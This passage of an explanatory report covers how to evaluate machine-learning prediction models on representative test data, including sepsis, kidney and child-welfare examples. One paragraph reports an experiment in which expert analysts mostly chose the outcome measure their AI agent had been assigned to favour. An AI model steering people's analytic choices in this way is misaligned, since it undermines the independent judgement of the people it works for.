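# Reproducible and traceable evaluation of machine-learning predictions on representative test data

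## What an evaluation of predictions measures

A predictive model is a computer program that estimates something unknown about a person or a case from things already known. A machine-learning model derives its rule for doing so from past cases, rather than from a programmer as older programs did. Hospitals use such models to estimate who has a disease, lenders to estimate who will repay, and public authorities to choose which claims to check. To evaluate the predictions, someone runs the model on cases with known outcomes and measures how closely the predictions match those outcomes.

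Much of the guidance on evaluating predictions comes from medicine, where there are far more models than good tests of them. In *PROBAST+AI*, a tool for appraising studies of health prediction models, Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) note that researchers published 381 prognostic models for covid-19 in the first 15 months of the pandemic. They also report that two decades of reviews have found most published models to be of poor quality, with performance figures at high risk of bias. Bias here means systematically overestimating or underestimating how well a model performs for the people it is meant for.

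### From a prediction to a decision

For a yes-or-no outcome, a model usually outputs a probability. QR4, an example from Moons and colleagues, estimates a person's chance of a cardiovascular event within the next ten years. To turn a risk of, say, 12% into a decision, someone has to choose a decision threshold. Only people at or above it get the intervention, such as a referral, a further test, or a fraud check.

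Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the threshold should be based on the consequences of the possible errors, not chosen to maximise some statistic. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is to perform advanced surgery when this probability is 10% or more, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from several countries put the reasonable range at 5% (19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (three unnecessary operations for every two necessary ones). The choice of threshold therefore depends on a judgement about harm, and evaluators who judge differently will report different error rates for the same model.

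### Training, validation and test data

Developers fit a model to training data by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs come close to the known outcomes. They then use validation data to compare candidate versions and to choose the settings that fitting leaves open, such as the size of a neural network. The test set, which is used last, consists of cases with known outcomes that played no part in building the model. The EU's AI Act makes the same distinctions in *Article 3* (European Commission text), under which testing data serve to confirm a system's expected performance before it goes on the market or into service.

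The separation matters because a model can learn accidental patterns in its training data that hold nowhere else, so its performance on those data overstates how well it predicts new cases. Validation scores are also too high, though usually by less, because the best-scoring of many candidates comes out ahead partly by luck. The test score is too high as well if the model receives information during development or testing that it would not have in real use. This is called leakage, and a common form is test cases appearing in the training data.

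In medical papers, "validation data" usually means what computer scientists call test data. In this report it means data used for tuning, as it does in computing. "External validation" has its medical meaning of testing a finished model on data from a different place, period or group than the development data. For example, the developers of ADNEX used data on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and a later study externally validated the model on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019.

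### The basic measures

Suppose a clinic tests a finished model on 1,000 people, of whom 30 have an undiagnosed disease. The prevalence, or share of people with the disease, is 3%. For simplicity, the model assigns each person one of only three predicted risks, and the clinic flags everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or above.

| Predicted risk | People | With the disease | Without it | At a 10% threshold |
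|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 | 15 | 35 | flagged |
| 12% | 50 | 6 | 44 | flagged |
| 1% | 900 | 9 | 891 | not flagged |
| Total | 1,000 | 30 | 970 | 100 flagged |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags: 21 of 30, or 70%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged: 891 of 970, or 91.9%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are true cases: 21 of 100, or 21%. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, sensitivity and specificity start from the outcome, which nobody knows at the moment of prediction. PPV starts from the flag, which is what the doctor and the patient actually have in front of them. The three are linked by a formula:

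PPV = (sens × prev) / (sens × prev + (1 − spec) × (1 − prev))

The term sens × prev is the share of all people whom the model flags correctly, here 0.70 × 0.03 = 0.021. The other term is the share it flags wrongly, 0.0814 × 0.97 = 0.079. Dividing 0.021 by the sum of the two terms, 0.100, gives a PPV of 21% again. Because prevalence enters the formula, the same sensitivity and specificity give a lower PPV where the condition is rarer.

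Accuracy, the share of all people whom the model classifies correctly, is a poor guide when cases are rare. The model above classifies 912 people correctly, an accuracy of 91.2%. A rule that flagged nobody would be 97% accurate but would miss every case. The figures also depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 20%, the clinic would flag only 50 people, PPV would rise to 30%, and sensitivity would drop to 50%.

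The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a choice of threshold, because the curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity at every threshold. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random case above a random non-case, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The table contains 30 × 970 = 29,100 pairs of one case and one non-case. The case has the higher predicted risk in 19,371 pairs, and the two tie in 8,808. The AUROC is therefore (19,371 + 8,808 / 2) / 29,100, or 0.82.

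Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. It is perfect in the table's invented data: 15 of the 50 people with a predicted risk of 30% have the disease, as do 6 of the 50 at 12% and 9 of the 900 at 1%. Dividing every predicted risk by four doesn't change the order of the people or the AUROC, but the highest risk is then 7.5%, nobody reaches the threshold, and the clinic misses all 30 cases. A calibration check detects the error because the predicted risks add up to 7.5 expected cases, while 30 occurred.

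Real models show milder versions of this. In the external validation of ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues found a high AUROC of 0.91, but also 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of the predicted risks. At the 10% threshold, the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour, and missed 20 women who had one. Its sensitivity was 95%, its specificity 64% and its PPV 72%.

None of these figures shows whether a model is worth using, and Van Calster and colleagues say that no AUROC value could. They recommend adding a measure that weighs the errors, such as net benefit. This is the proportion of true positives minus the proportion of false positives, with each false positive weighted by the odds of the threshold. At a 10% threshold the odds are 1 to 9, so the invented model has a net benefit of 21 − 79/9, or about 12 per 1,000 people. Flagging nobody would give zero and flagging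 everybody about −78, so the model is better than both by this measure. The published version of their paper, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists four things as essential to report: AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome group.

### Five properties of an evaluation

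Two clinics can report the same AUROC of 0.82, yet one result can deserve much more trust than the other. Much of the difference depends on whether each evaluation is reproducible, representative, replicable, traceable and independent. An evaluation can easily have one of these properties and lack another.

An evaluation is reproducible if others get the same result from the same data, model and procedure, within stated limits. The limits are necessary because rounding in computer arithmetic can differ between machines, as *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) explains. If the clinic publishes everything, every outsider who repeats the calculation may get 0.82. But if the 1,000 people were all patients of a specialist hospital and the model is meant for family doctors, that reproducible score describes the wrong population. The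 National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) illustrates this with arrows clustered in the outer ring of an archery target. Someone who cannot see the bull's eye cannot tell from the cluster that the archer is missing.

A representative test set lets an evaluator estimate a model's performance in the target population and in the groups that matter within it. The target population is the people or cases, in a stated place and period, on which the model will be used. If a clinic tests a model on a proper random sample of family doctors' patients but cannot release the records or the code, its evaluation is representative, but outsiders cannot reproduce it. Similar obstacles to reproduction were common when *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues, 2019) surveyed health research. About 51% of the health papers it examined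 used public datasets and about 13% released code, compared with 50% of language-processing papers that released code.

A finding is replicable if a new study, with new data or a new implementation, supports the same conclusion. Suppose outsiders reproduce the clinic's 0.82 exactly, but a second hospital tests the model on its own patients and gets 0.65. The evaluation was reproducible, but its conclusion did not replicate. McDermott and colleagues give reasons to expect such cases: health data differ in structure between institutions, drift over time and are affected by hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that influence both the inputs and the outcome.

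Traceable means that a reader can follow each reported number back to the predictions, data, model version and code that produced it. Traceability does not guarantee reproducibility. If the clinic kept a full log and every prediction, an auditor can recompute the 0.82 from them, but nobody can generate the predictions again if the vendor has withdrawn that version of the model. The geophysicist Jon Claerbout set a standard that supports both traceability and reproducibility. According to Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, he required his doctoral students from at least 1990 to leave their theses so that a colleague could rebuild the calculations and final figures with a single command.

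An evaluation is independent if the person or body doing the testing has no stake in the result. An independent evaluation can still use an unrepresentative test set, for example if a university group with no ties to the vendor tests the model on student volunteers because they are easy to recruit. Here "independent" always refers to the evaluator, but many authors apply the word to the data or the procedure. Van Calster and colleagues describe even internal validation, which a model's own developers can carry out, as an independent evaluation of the selected model. The AI Act likewise defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" without specifying who performs it, and has a separate term, "third-party", for assessment by outside bodies.

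### Conflicting uses of "reproducible" and "replicable"

Some fields use "reproduce" and "replicate" with opposite meanings. Barba sorted the literature into authors who make no distinction, authors who say "reproduce" for rerunning the original code on the original data and "replicate" for a new study, and authors who do the reverse. She traced the reversed usage to a 2009 machine-learning workshop paper by Chris Drummond, who offered little justification for it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, adopted the reversed meanings in 2016 for the badges it puts on articles. Its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) exchanged the two definitions to match other sciences. ACM left the old badges as they were, so a "replicated" badge from before mid-May 2020 means what "reproduced" means now.

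Machine-learning researchers also use "reproducible" for much more than these two meanings. Raff and colleagues reviewed 101 papers published since 2017 and presented as work on repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, and sorted them into eight topics. The largest group, about 20%, was about how to choose between competing models. Only 17% were mainly about whether a different team could obtain the results with the original code and data. To reduce the confusion, *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) proposes a finer division into five terms, including dependent and independent reproducibility.

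The terms reproducibility and replicability are enough for most purposes, and this report uses them much as the National Academies do. Reproducibility means consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability means consistent results across studies that each obtained their own data. The one difference is that this report also counts running an independently written implementation on the original data as an attempt at replication, which agrees with the current ACM definition.

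### What makes a domain sensitive

A sensitive domain is an area, such as health, credit, welfare, employment or policing, where a wrong prediction can seriously harm a person. An error rate is an average over a test set, but the full effect of each error falls on one person. In the table above, the sensitivity of 70% does not lessen the harm to any of the nine people who have the disease but are not flagged.

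The person often cannot avoid or reverse the decision. *Article 7* of the AI Act lists the criteria the European Commission must weigh before it adds a use to the law's high-risk list. They include whether people can reasonably opt out of the outcome, whether they are in a weak position relative to whoever uses the system, and how easily someone can correct the result. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Applicants for public benefits meet several of these criteria, because *Recital 58* describes them as typically dependent on the benefits and vulnerable in relation to the authority that grants them.

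Many of these errors are also invisible to the person harmed. A patient whom the model wrongly fails to flag is not told. A rejected borrower learns of the refusal but seldom of the score behind it, and the lender never learns whether that borrower would have repaid. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can discriminate or calibrate well after release and still harm patients through self-fulfilling prophecies. If a doctor withholds treatment because a model predicts that the patient will do badly, the patient may do badly for lack of treatment, which makes the mistaken prediction look correct. Complaints from the people affected are therefore a weak safeguard in these domains, and the evaluation has to find many of the errors.

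## Stating the claim before testing it

The same predictions can produce very different scores, depending on what the evaluator counts as a case and how far ahead the model must predict correctly. The evaluator should therefore write down the claim before calculating any score. A complete claim has eight parts, shown in the table for an invented hospital that wants to test an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail.

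| Part of the claim | Entry in the hospital's plan |
|---|---|
| Target population | Adults in the emergency department and on general wards, January to June 2027 |
| Outcome | Sepsis, under a named published definition |
| Moment of prediction | Every hour from two hours after arrival, until a clinician orders antibiotics or a test for sepsis |
| Time horizon | The next eight hours |
| Unit counted | Each hourly prediction, with results per stay as a secondary analysis |
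| Threshold | Alert at a score of 25 or more; staff would review a patient at a 5% risk of sepsis |
| Comparator | The nurses' existing checklist, as well as alerting for everyone and for no one |
| Failure | Net benefit at a 5% risk no higher than the checklist's |

The same choices arise in other domains. A benefits office testing a fraud model has to decide whether to count claims or claimants, and whether an honest overpayment counts as a case. Camacho (2025), in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, advises basing such decisions on how people will use the model. If a hospital only wants to improve its own practice, testing on two further groups of its own patients may be enough, but a claim about hospitals in general needs much more evidence.

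### The outcome

The outcome in the data is often a stand-in for something that nobody recorded. A well-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. The programmes were meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted the next year's health-care costs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at an academic hospital with both their costs and their health.

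The algorithm treated Black and White patients alike when judged on cost, but not when judged on health. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. At the score that automatically put a patient forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for the lower cost, including poorer access to care and less trust in it. In a simulation that removed the health gap between Black and White patients with the same score, the Black share of those put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

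The team then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different outcome, and tested them on a held-out third of the data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the model for total cost and 26.7% under the model for chronic conditions. The models performed similarly by the usual measures. They differed most at predicting cost, where the cost model's highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all spending and the conditions model's group for 12.1%. A larger or more representative test set would not have exposed the problem as long as cost remained the outcome. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would also have passed a conventional check of its suitability as a measure.

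According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new outcome that combined predicted cost with predicted chronic conditions, which greatly reduced the disparity. A later paper, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, presents AEquity, a tool for catching a biased outcome sooner by comparing candidate outcomes by race. In similar data, it identified the biased outcome from a sample of 1,024 patients.

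The problem is harder in criminal justice, because nobody can observe all the crimes people commit. Models of reoffending usually predict arrest instead, and *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) cites research questioning whether arrest represents offending equally well for different races. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends checking whether a conclusion holds for several stand-ins, such as re-arrest and failure to appear in court, and under different assumptions about how each relates to the real target. Health needs can be measured with a detailed assessment, so an evaluator who can't afford to assess everyone could assess a sample of the test cases and see how well the cheaper stand-in agrees with the results.

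Past decisions can also distort the recorded outcome. Suppose that 40% of children with a certain family history come to harm if nobody intervenes, and that an investigation by the child-welfare agency lowers this to 10%. If the agency investigated 90% of these children, the recorded rate of harm is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%. A model that predicts the recorded outcome will rate such children as fairly safe, and staff who trust it may stop investigating the cases where investigation helped most. The claim should therefore specify the outcome under a particular decision, here the risk of harm if the agency does not investigate. One way to estimate this risk is to train and test only on children whom the agency did not investigate. This works if the records include everything that influenced both the agency's choice and the outcome, and if the agency left some children of every kind uninvestigated.

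Analysts who leave this choice to an AI assistant can easily get it wrong. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 large language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, health care and employment. Without guidance, the five newest models produced code that accounted for past decisions in 78% of employment responses, but in only 23% for child welfare and 2% for health care. In 57% of their child-welfare responses, the text mentioned the problem but the code did not address it. When the request stated the target, the necessary assumption and the method, 99–100% of the responses were right. Zhang and Coston also cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Both results are reasons to choose the outcome before using an assistant.

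Even an outcome with an agreed name may have several definitions. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested one model on 198,494 hospital visits using three standard definitions. Its AUROC was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which is common in research, and 0.85 under one designed for public-health surveillance. PPV was instead highest under Sepsis-3 at every threshold. An evaluator who chose the definition after seeing these results could make the model look better or worse.

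### The moment of prediction and the time horizon

A warning is of little use once clinicians have recognised the problem themselves. Dutta and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using only predictions made before certain orders. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the cut-off was the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, but it did not fall when the cut-off was the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. "Before treatment" is therefore too vague for a plan, which has to specify the event that ends the prediction period.

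The time horizon is how long after a prediction the outcome may occur and still count. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues scored the same predictions with different horizons. With a four-hour horizon, PPV was between 2% and 4%, depending on the health system. When the horizon was the rest of the hospital stay, PPV was between 13% and 26%, because an alert counted as correct even if sepsis began days later. The long horizon suits a team drawing up a watchlist, but a team that will start treatment as soon as the alert appears needs the short one.

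### The unit counted

The model in both studies was the Epic Sepsis Model version 2, part of Epic's electronic health record software. It gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, so a hospital stay can produce hundreds of predictions but at most one first onset of sepsis. The evaluator has to decide whether to count stays or predictions.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both with the same data in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They used 31,951 stays, including emergency visits, at the three hospitals of the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 stays (3.3%). The model ran silently, so its scores could not influence the staff. A score of 25 or more counted as an alert.

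First they gave each stay a single score, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for stays with sepsis and the highest at any time for the others. The AUROC was 0.86, sensitivity was 62% and PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alarms for every true one. Then they evaluated predictions hour by hour. For every hour from the second hour after admission, they took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They averaged the hourly results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and PPV to about 4%, or 24 false alarms for every true one.

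A patient might set off alerts in hours 3 and 38 and develop sepsis in hour 40. Counting by stay records this patient as a success and ignores the alert in hour 3, while counting by prediction records that alert as false because no sepsis followed within eight hours. Counting by stay also records only one false alarm for a patient without sepsis who triggers many alerts. The median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for those with it, so most patients without sepsis had little time to trigger a false alarm.

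Tuttle and colleagues object to counting by stay mainly because the evaluator uses the time of onset to select the score, and no clinician knows that time in advance. Sensitivity then applies to an eight-hour window and specificity to a whole stay. Each can be interpreted alone, but an AUROC that combines them does not correspond to any decision a clinician makes.

The drop at Tufts may be larger than usual. Averaging hour by hour probably contributed to it, since each hourly AUROC compares only patients still in the hospital, and many of the easiest non-cases have already gone home. Dutta and colleagues tested a version retrained on local data with the same eight-hour horizon and saw AUROC fall only from 0.89 to 0.84.

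A hospital can use results per stay to estimate what share of its sepsis patients would get an alert before onset, and how many patients the staff would have to review at least once. Results per prediction help a nurse judge how far to trust the current alert, and help a manager estimate how many alerts the ward will have to handle. These results also depend on the rules for showing alerts. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts, and when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They think that early false alarms muted later alerts that would have come nearer to the onset of sepsis. If a hospital intends to mute alerts, its plan should include the muting rule.

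### The threshold, the comparator and failure

Whether 14.5% is a good PPV depends on the risk at which the staff would want to act. With t standing for that risk, the formula for net benefit is:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true alarms, FP the number of false alarms and n the number of cases tested. The last factor is the weight on each false alarm, which is 1/9 at t = 10%.

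The model at Tufts raised true alarms in about 20 of every 1,000 stays. Its PPV was 14.5%, which implies false alarms in about 118 (20 × 0.855/0.145). At a risk threshold of t = 10%, net benefit is 0.020 − 0.118 × 0.10/0.90, or about +0.007, equivalent to finding seven sepsis cases per 1,000 stays with no false alarms. At t = 15%, it is 0.020 − 0.118 × 0.15/0.85, or about −0.001, so a hospital whose staff would act only at a risk of 15% or more would do slightly better with no alerts.

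The formula equals zero when t/(1 − t) = TP/FP, so its sign changes where t equals the PPV, TP/(TP + FP), which is 14.5% here. Reviewing every patient is better than using the model if t is below the risk among unflagged patients, which was 1.5% at Tufts. The alert is therefore worth having only for staff whose t lies between 1.5% and 14.5%. If the hospital counts predictions instead of patients, the upper limit drops to about 4%, and the alert is no longer worth having for staff who would act at 10%.

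An evaluator who chose t after seeing the results could thus pick a value that gives the verdict they want. The plan should fix t, or a narrow range for it, and give the reasons. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage*, for example, evaluates net benefit at risks of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, all of them above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8–3.5% but below the point where doing nothing would be unreasonable. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which tests screening for opioid misuse, plots net benefit from 5% to 50% as a decision curve. The curve is informative, but over so wide a range most models will look useful at some value of t.

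The plan also needs to state the score that triggers an alert, which is not the same as t. An Epic score of 25 does not mean a 25% risk, and the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the health systems that Wong and colleagues studied.

A model should be compared with what would happen without it. Wong and colleagues compared a model with its previous version, which the hospitals already had, and with the time at which clinicians first ordered a relevant test or antibiotics. The comparison should also include simple rules. In Camacho's simulation of a condition with a prevalence of 1%, a classifier did worse than always predicting "no" when all errors counted equally, but better when each missed case counted as much as 100 false alarms. The comparison is fair only if both methods are tested on the same cases with the same weights.

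The plan should define failure as a result that could realistically occur. Almost any model would pass if failure meant "AUROC below 0.5", but many could fail if it meant "net benefit no higher than the current checklist's". The plan should also cover the case where the test set is too small to show whether the model has a higher net benefit than the checklist. In a sensitive domain, treating that case as failure is reasonable because the people affected by the model's errors did not choose the model.

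### Fixing the plan in advance

Three definitions of sepsis, three time horizons and two thresholds give 18 PPVs from one set of predictions. If a team publishes only the best one, readers will expect too much of the model, even though no data was invented. There is good evidence that this kind of selective reporting happens.

White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, extracted 306,888 AUROC values from the abstracts of medical papers. Many researchers call a model "good" or "excellent" once its AUROC passes 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, although these thresholds have no scientific basis. If nobody were aiming for them, the distribution of values should be smooth, but there were too many values just above each threshold and too few just below. White and colleagues list ways to push a value over a threshold, including changing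 the outcome, removing cases that are hard to fit and rounding 0.79 up to 0.8. Journals that prefer impressive results could produce part of the pattern, but it also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which welcomes negative findings. The study can't identify in which papers this happened, and some researchers may have thought they were following normal practice.

A dated plan makes such choices visible, because readers can compare what the team intended with what it reported. Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*, recommend registering the plan on a public site such as ClinicalTrials.gov or the Open Science Framework. Teams that fear others will publish their idea first can keep the details private until publication. Collins and colleagues accept that a machine-learning plan may have to leave some modelling decisions open, and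 advise stating which ones. This advice matters less for a test of a finished model, because little remains to decide except the eight parts of the claim.

No rule requires researchers to register studies of prediction models. Registration is routine for clinical trials, but researchers still depart from their plans. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* lists the ways they do this. Some drop the main outcome or promote a secondary one in its place. Others keep the outcome but change the time of measurement, for example from 24 hours to one hour. The sepsis evaluator could similarly switch definitions, lead with the AUROC per stay after planning to count predictions, or lengthen the horizon.

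Some changes are legitimate, for instance if the hospital replaces a laboratory test halfway through the study. The evaluator should then record the date and the reason, state whether anyone had already seen the model's scores, and report the original analysis next to the new one where the data still allow it.

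## Building a test set that represents the people concerned

An evaluation plan usually names a target population that nobody can test in full, such as all the patients a hospital will see next year. The evaluator scores the model on some cases and draws conclusions about everyone else. Whether those conclusions hold depends on how the cases entered the test set and whether their recorded outcomes are correct.

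### Three meanings of "representative"

Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Representativity*, distinguish three meanings of "representative sample". In the probabilistic sense, a sample is representative if every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. A random draw from a full list of patients meets this standard even if it happens to pick few old people. Official statistics rely on such samples because the estimates don't depend on any theory about the population. Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning*, show that such samples also let an evaluator estimate without bias how a model performs on people outside the sample, whatever algorithm produced the model.

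In the coverage sense, a sample is representative if it includes enough members of every group that matters. This may mean making a small group's share of the sample larger than its share of the population, so the two sets of proportions need not match. In the purpose-driven sense, a sample is representative if it can be used to answer the question at hand. The same patients might be suitable for testing a model of one disease but not a model of another.

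A sample can meet one of these standards and fail another. A simple random sample of 1,000 patients will include about ten from a group that makes up 1% of the population, which is too few to support conclusions about that group. A hospital that recruits 200 volunteers from each of five ethnic groups covers all five, but it can't tell how the volunteers differ from the people who didn't take part. Evaluators want to know how the model performs in the target population and in particular groups within it. Known selection chances give the most dependable estimates for the population, and estimates for the groups also require coverage.

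Testing a model may require a representative sample, because how many cases it misses among a clinic's patients is a descriptive question. Morales-Forero and colleagues cite Rothman and other epidemiologists, who argue against aiming for representative samples in research into causes. They hold that such research depends on controlling for confounders and can do without a sample that mirrors the population, but they accept that descriptive work may need one.

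Morales-Forero and colleagues also propose a measure called predictive representativity. In its practical form, it is the model's score in a group minus its score in the whole population, and a value near zero counts as good. The measure is useful, but it describes the model rather than the test set, because a test set can represent a group well and still show that the model fails that group.

### From a population to a set of labelled cases

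A hypothetical health service wants to use a model to find undiagnosed kidney disease among the 400,000 adults registered with its family doctors. About 80,000 of them live in rural areas and 320,000 in towns, and 2% of each group have the disease. The evaluation plan already defines this population, so the evaluator starts by deciding which groups within it need separate results. One way to choose them is to ask where the model is likely to fail. For example, if rural patients have had fewer blood tests, the model has less information about them.

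Next, the evaluator chooses a sampling frame, which is the list from which to draw the sample. Here it could be the register of patients on a given day, which leaves out people without a family doctor and still contains some who have moved away. Lefeuvre, Combemale and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Sampling Workflows for Code Repositories*, point out that statistics can support a conclusion about the frame, but that extending it to the population requires an argument about who is missing from the list. That argument is harder to make for a hospital archive, which contains only people who were ill enough to come in.

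If the evaluator then draws 20,000 people at random, about 4,000 will be rural patients, of whom about 80 will have the disease. To learn more about rural patients, the evaluator can instead draw equal numbers separately from each area. Drawing separately from each area is called stratified sampling, and taking extra people from the smaller group is called oversampling.

| | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|
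| Registered adults | 80,000 | 320,000 |
| Drawn at random | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 8 | 1 in 32 |
| Weight | 8 | 32 |
| True cases in the sample | 200 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 140 | 184 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 92% |

The raw total is 324 of 400 true cases, or 81%, which is too low because rural patients make up half of the sample and only a fifth of the population. To correct this, the evaluator gives each person a weight of one divided by their chance of selection, so that each rural patient stands for 8 people and each urban patient for 32:

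Sensitivity = (140 × 8 + 184 × 32) / (200 × 8 + 200 × 32) = 7,008 / 8,000 = 87.6%

Some of the people drawn will not end up with a score, because they decline, their sample spoils, or their record is empty. The evaluator should record every loss with its reason and group, because the selection chances in the table hold only if everyone takes part. The losses can be very large. Morales-Forero and colleagues give the participation rate of UK Biobank, a large health study, as 5.5%. Where many people decline, the evaluator can at least compare those who declined with the participants on register data such as age and past diagnoses.

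Evaluators also need to record their own exclusions. Removing blurred images or doubtful diagnoses makes the test easier than real use, unless staff will also keep such cases away from the model. Many researchers don't describe how they selected their data. Lefeuvre and colleagues cite a review of studies that used collections of software code, which found that about 37% of the studies did not address how they had chosen the collections.

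Each remaining person needs a reference label, which is the outcome the evaluator treats as correct. The health service should give everyone in the sample the same kidney tests, whatever the model predicts. If it tested only the people the model flagged, it would never find the cases the model missed, and sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

Finally, the evaluator compares the sample with the population. Lefeuvre and colleagues suggest a chi-square test for categories such as sex and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for measurements such as age. In a very large sample, these tests will detect differences too small to matter, so the report should also give the size of each difference. A match on one characteristic does not guarantee a match on others; for example, a sample with the right mix of ages could still come entirely from clinics that use the same laboratory.

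### Prevalence in the test set

Many test sets contain equal numbers of cases and non-cases, because this gives precise results from few people when a condition is rare. In a test set of 500 cases and 500 non-cases, a model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% flags 450 cases and 50 non-cases, so its PPV is 90%. Among 1,000 of the health service's patients, only 20 have the disease. The model flags 18 of them and 98 of the other 980, so its PPV is 18/116, or about 16%. A doctor who relied on the test-set PPV would expect one flag in ten to be false, when about five in six are.

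A test set with equal numbers of people with and without the outcome is still useful. Its mix does not directly affect sensitivity or specificity, so the evaluator can combine both with the real prevalence to calculate the positive predictive value (PPV). Calibration and net benefit need a similar correction.

Adjusting for prevalence works only if the cases and non-cases in the test set resemble those in the population. Suppose the cases came from a kidney ward and the non-cases were healthy students. The test set would contain almost no mild disease and few people with conditions that look like kidney disease. Sensitivity and specificity would probably both be too high, and the adjustment would not correct them.

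Drawing people at the natural prevalence avoids this problem but can leave too few cases. Camacho simulated ten test sets of 1,000 for the same classifier. AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.86 when each set had 300 true cases, and from 0.77 to 0.89 when each had ten.

### Small groups and reweighting

Now suppose the health service saves money by using an existing hospital collection of 1,000 people with kidney disease. Rural patients make up 20% of the population and 20% of its true cases, but only 5% of the collection (50 people). The model flags 35 of the 50 rural patients (70%) and 874 of the 950 others (92%). Its overall sensitivity is therefore 90.9% in the collection, but 87.6% in the population.

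The difference amounts to about 260 of the 8,000 people with the disease. At 87.6%, the model misses 992 of them, of whom 480 are rural. Rural patients are a fifth of the total but account for almost half of the missed cases, which the overall figure doesn't show.

If the evaluator knows the population shares, reweighting can correct the total. The weight for each group is its share of the population divided by its share of the test set. That is 0.20/0.05 = 4 for rural patients and 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 for the others, and the weighted sensitivity is again 87.6%. With more characteristics, the general formula is:

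w(x) = share of people with characteristics x in the target population / their share in the test set

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) uses such weights for a related problem, in which the people who rate an AI system's answers differ from its future users. Its main assumption is that people with the same recorded characteristics would give the same ratings on average in both populations. For the kidney model, the equivalent assumption is that rural patients in the collection are as easy to detect as rural patients in general. If the 50 in the collection were those sick enough to travel to a city hospital, a weight of four would only amplify the error. Weights also can't make up for a group that is absent from the collection.

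Reweighting also makes results less certain. Guerdan and colleagues warn of high variance when some people had a very small chance of being sampled, since a few heavily weighted people can then dominate the result. They combine the weights with a model that predicts the missing ratings, and the combined estimate is valid if either the weights or the model is good enough. In the kidney example, the 95% interval around the weighted sensitivity is moderately wider, at about ±2.9 points compared with ±2.0 for a collection of the same size with the right proportion of rural patients.

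The sensitivity for rural patients alone is much less certain. An approximate 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n cases is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

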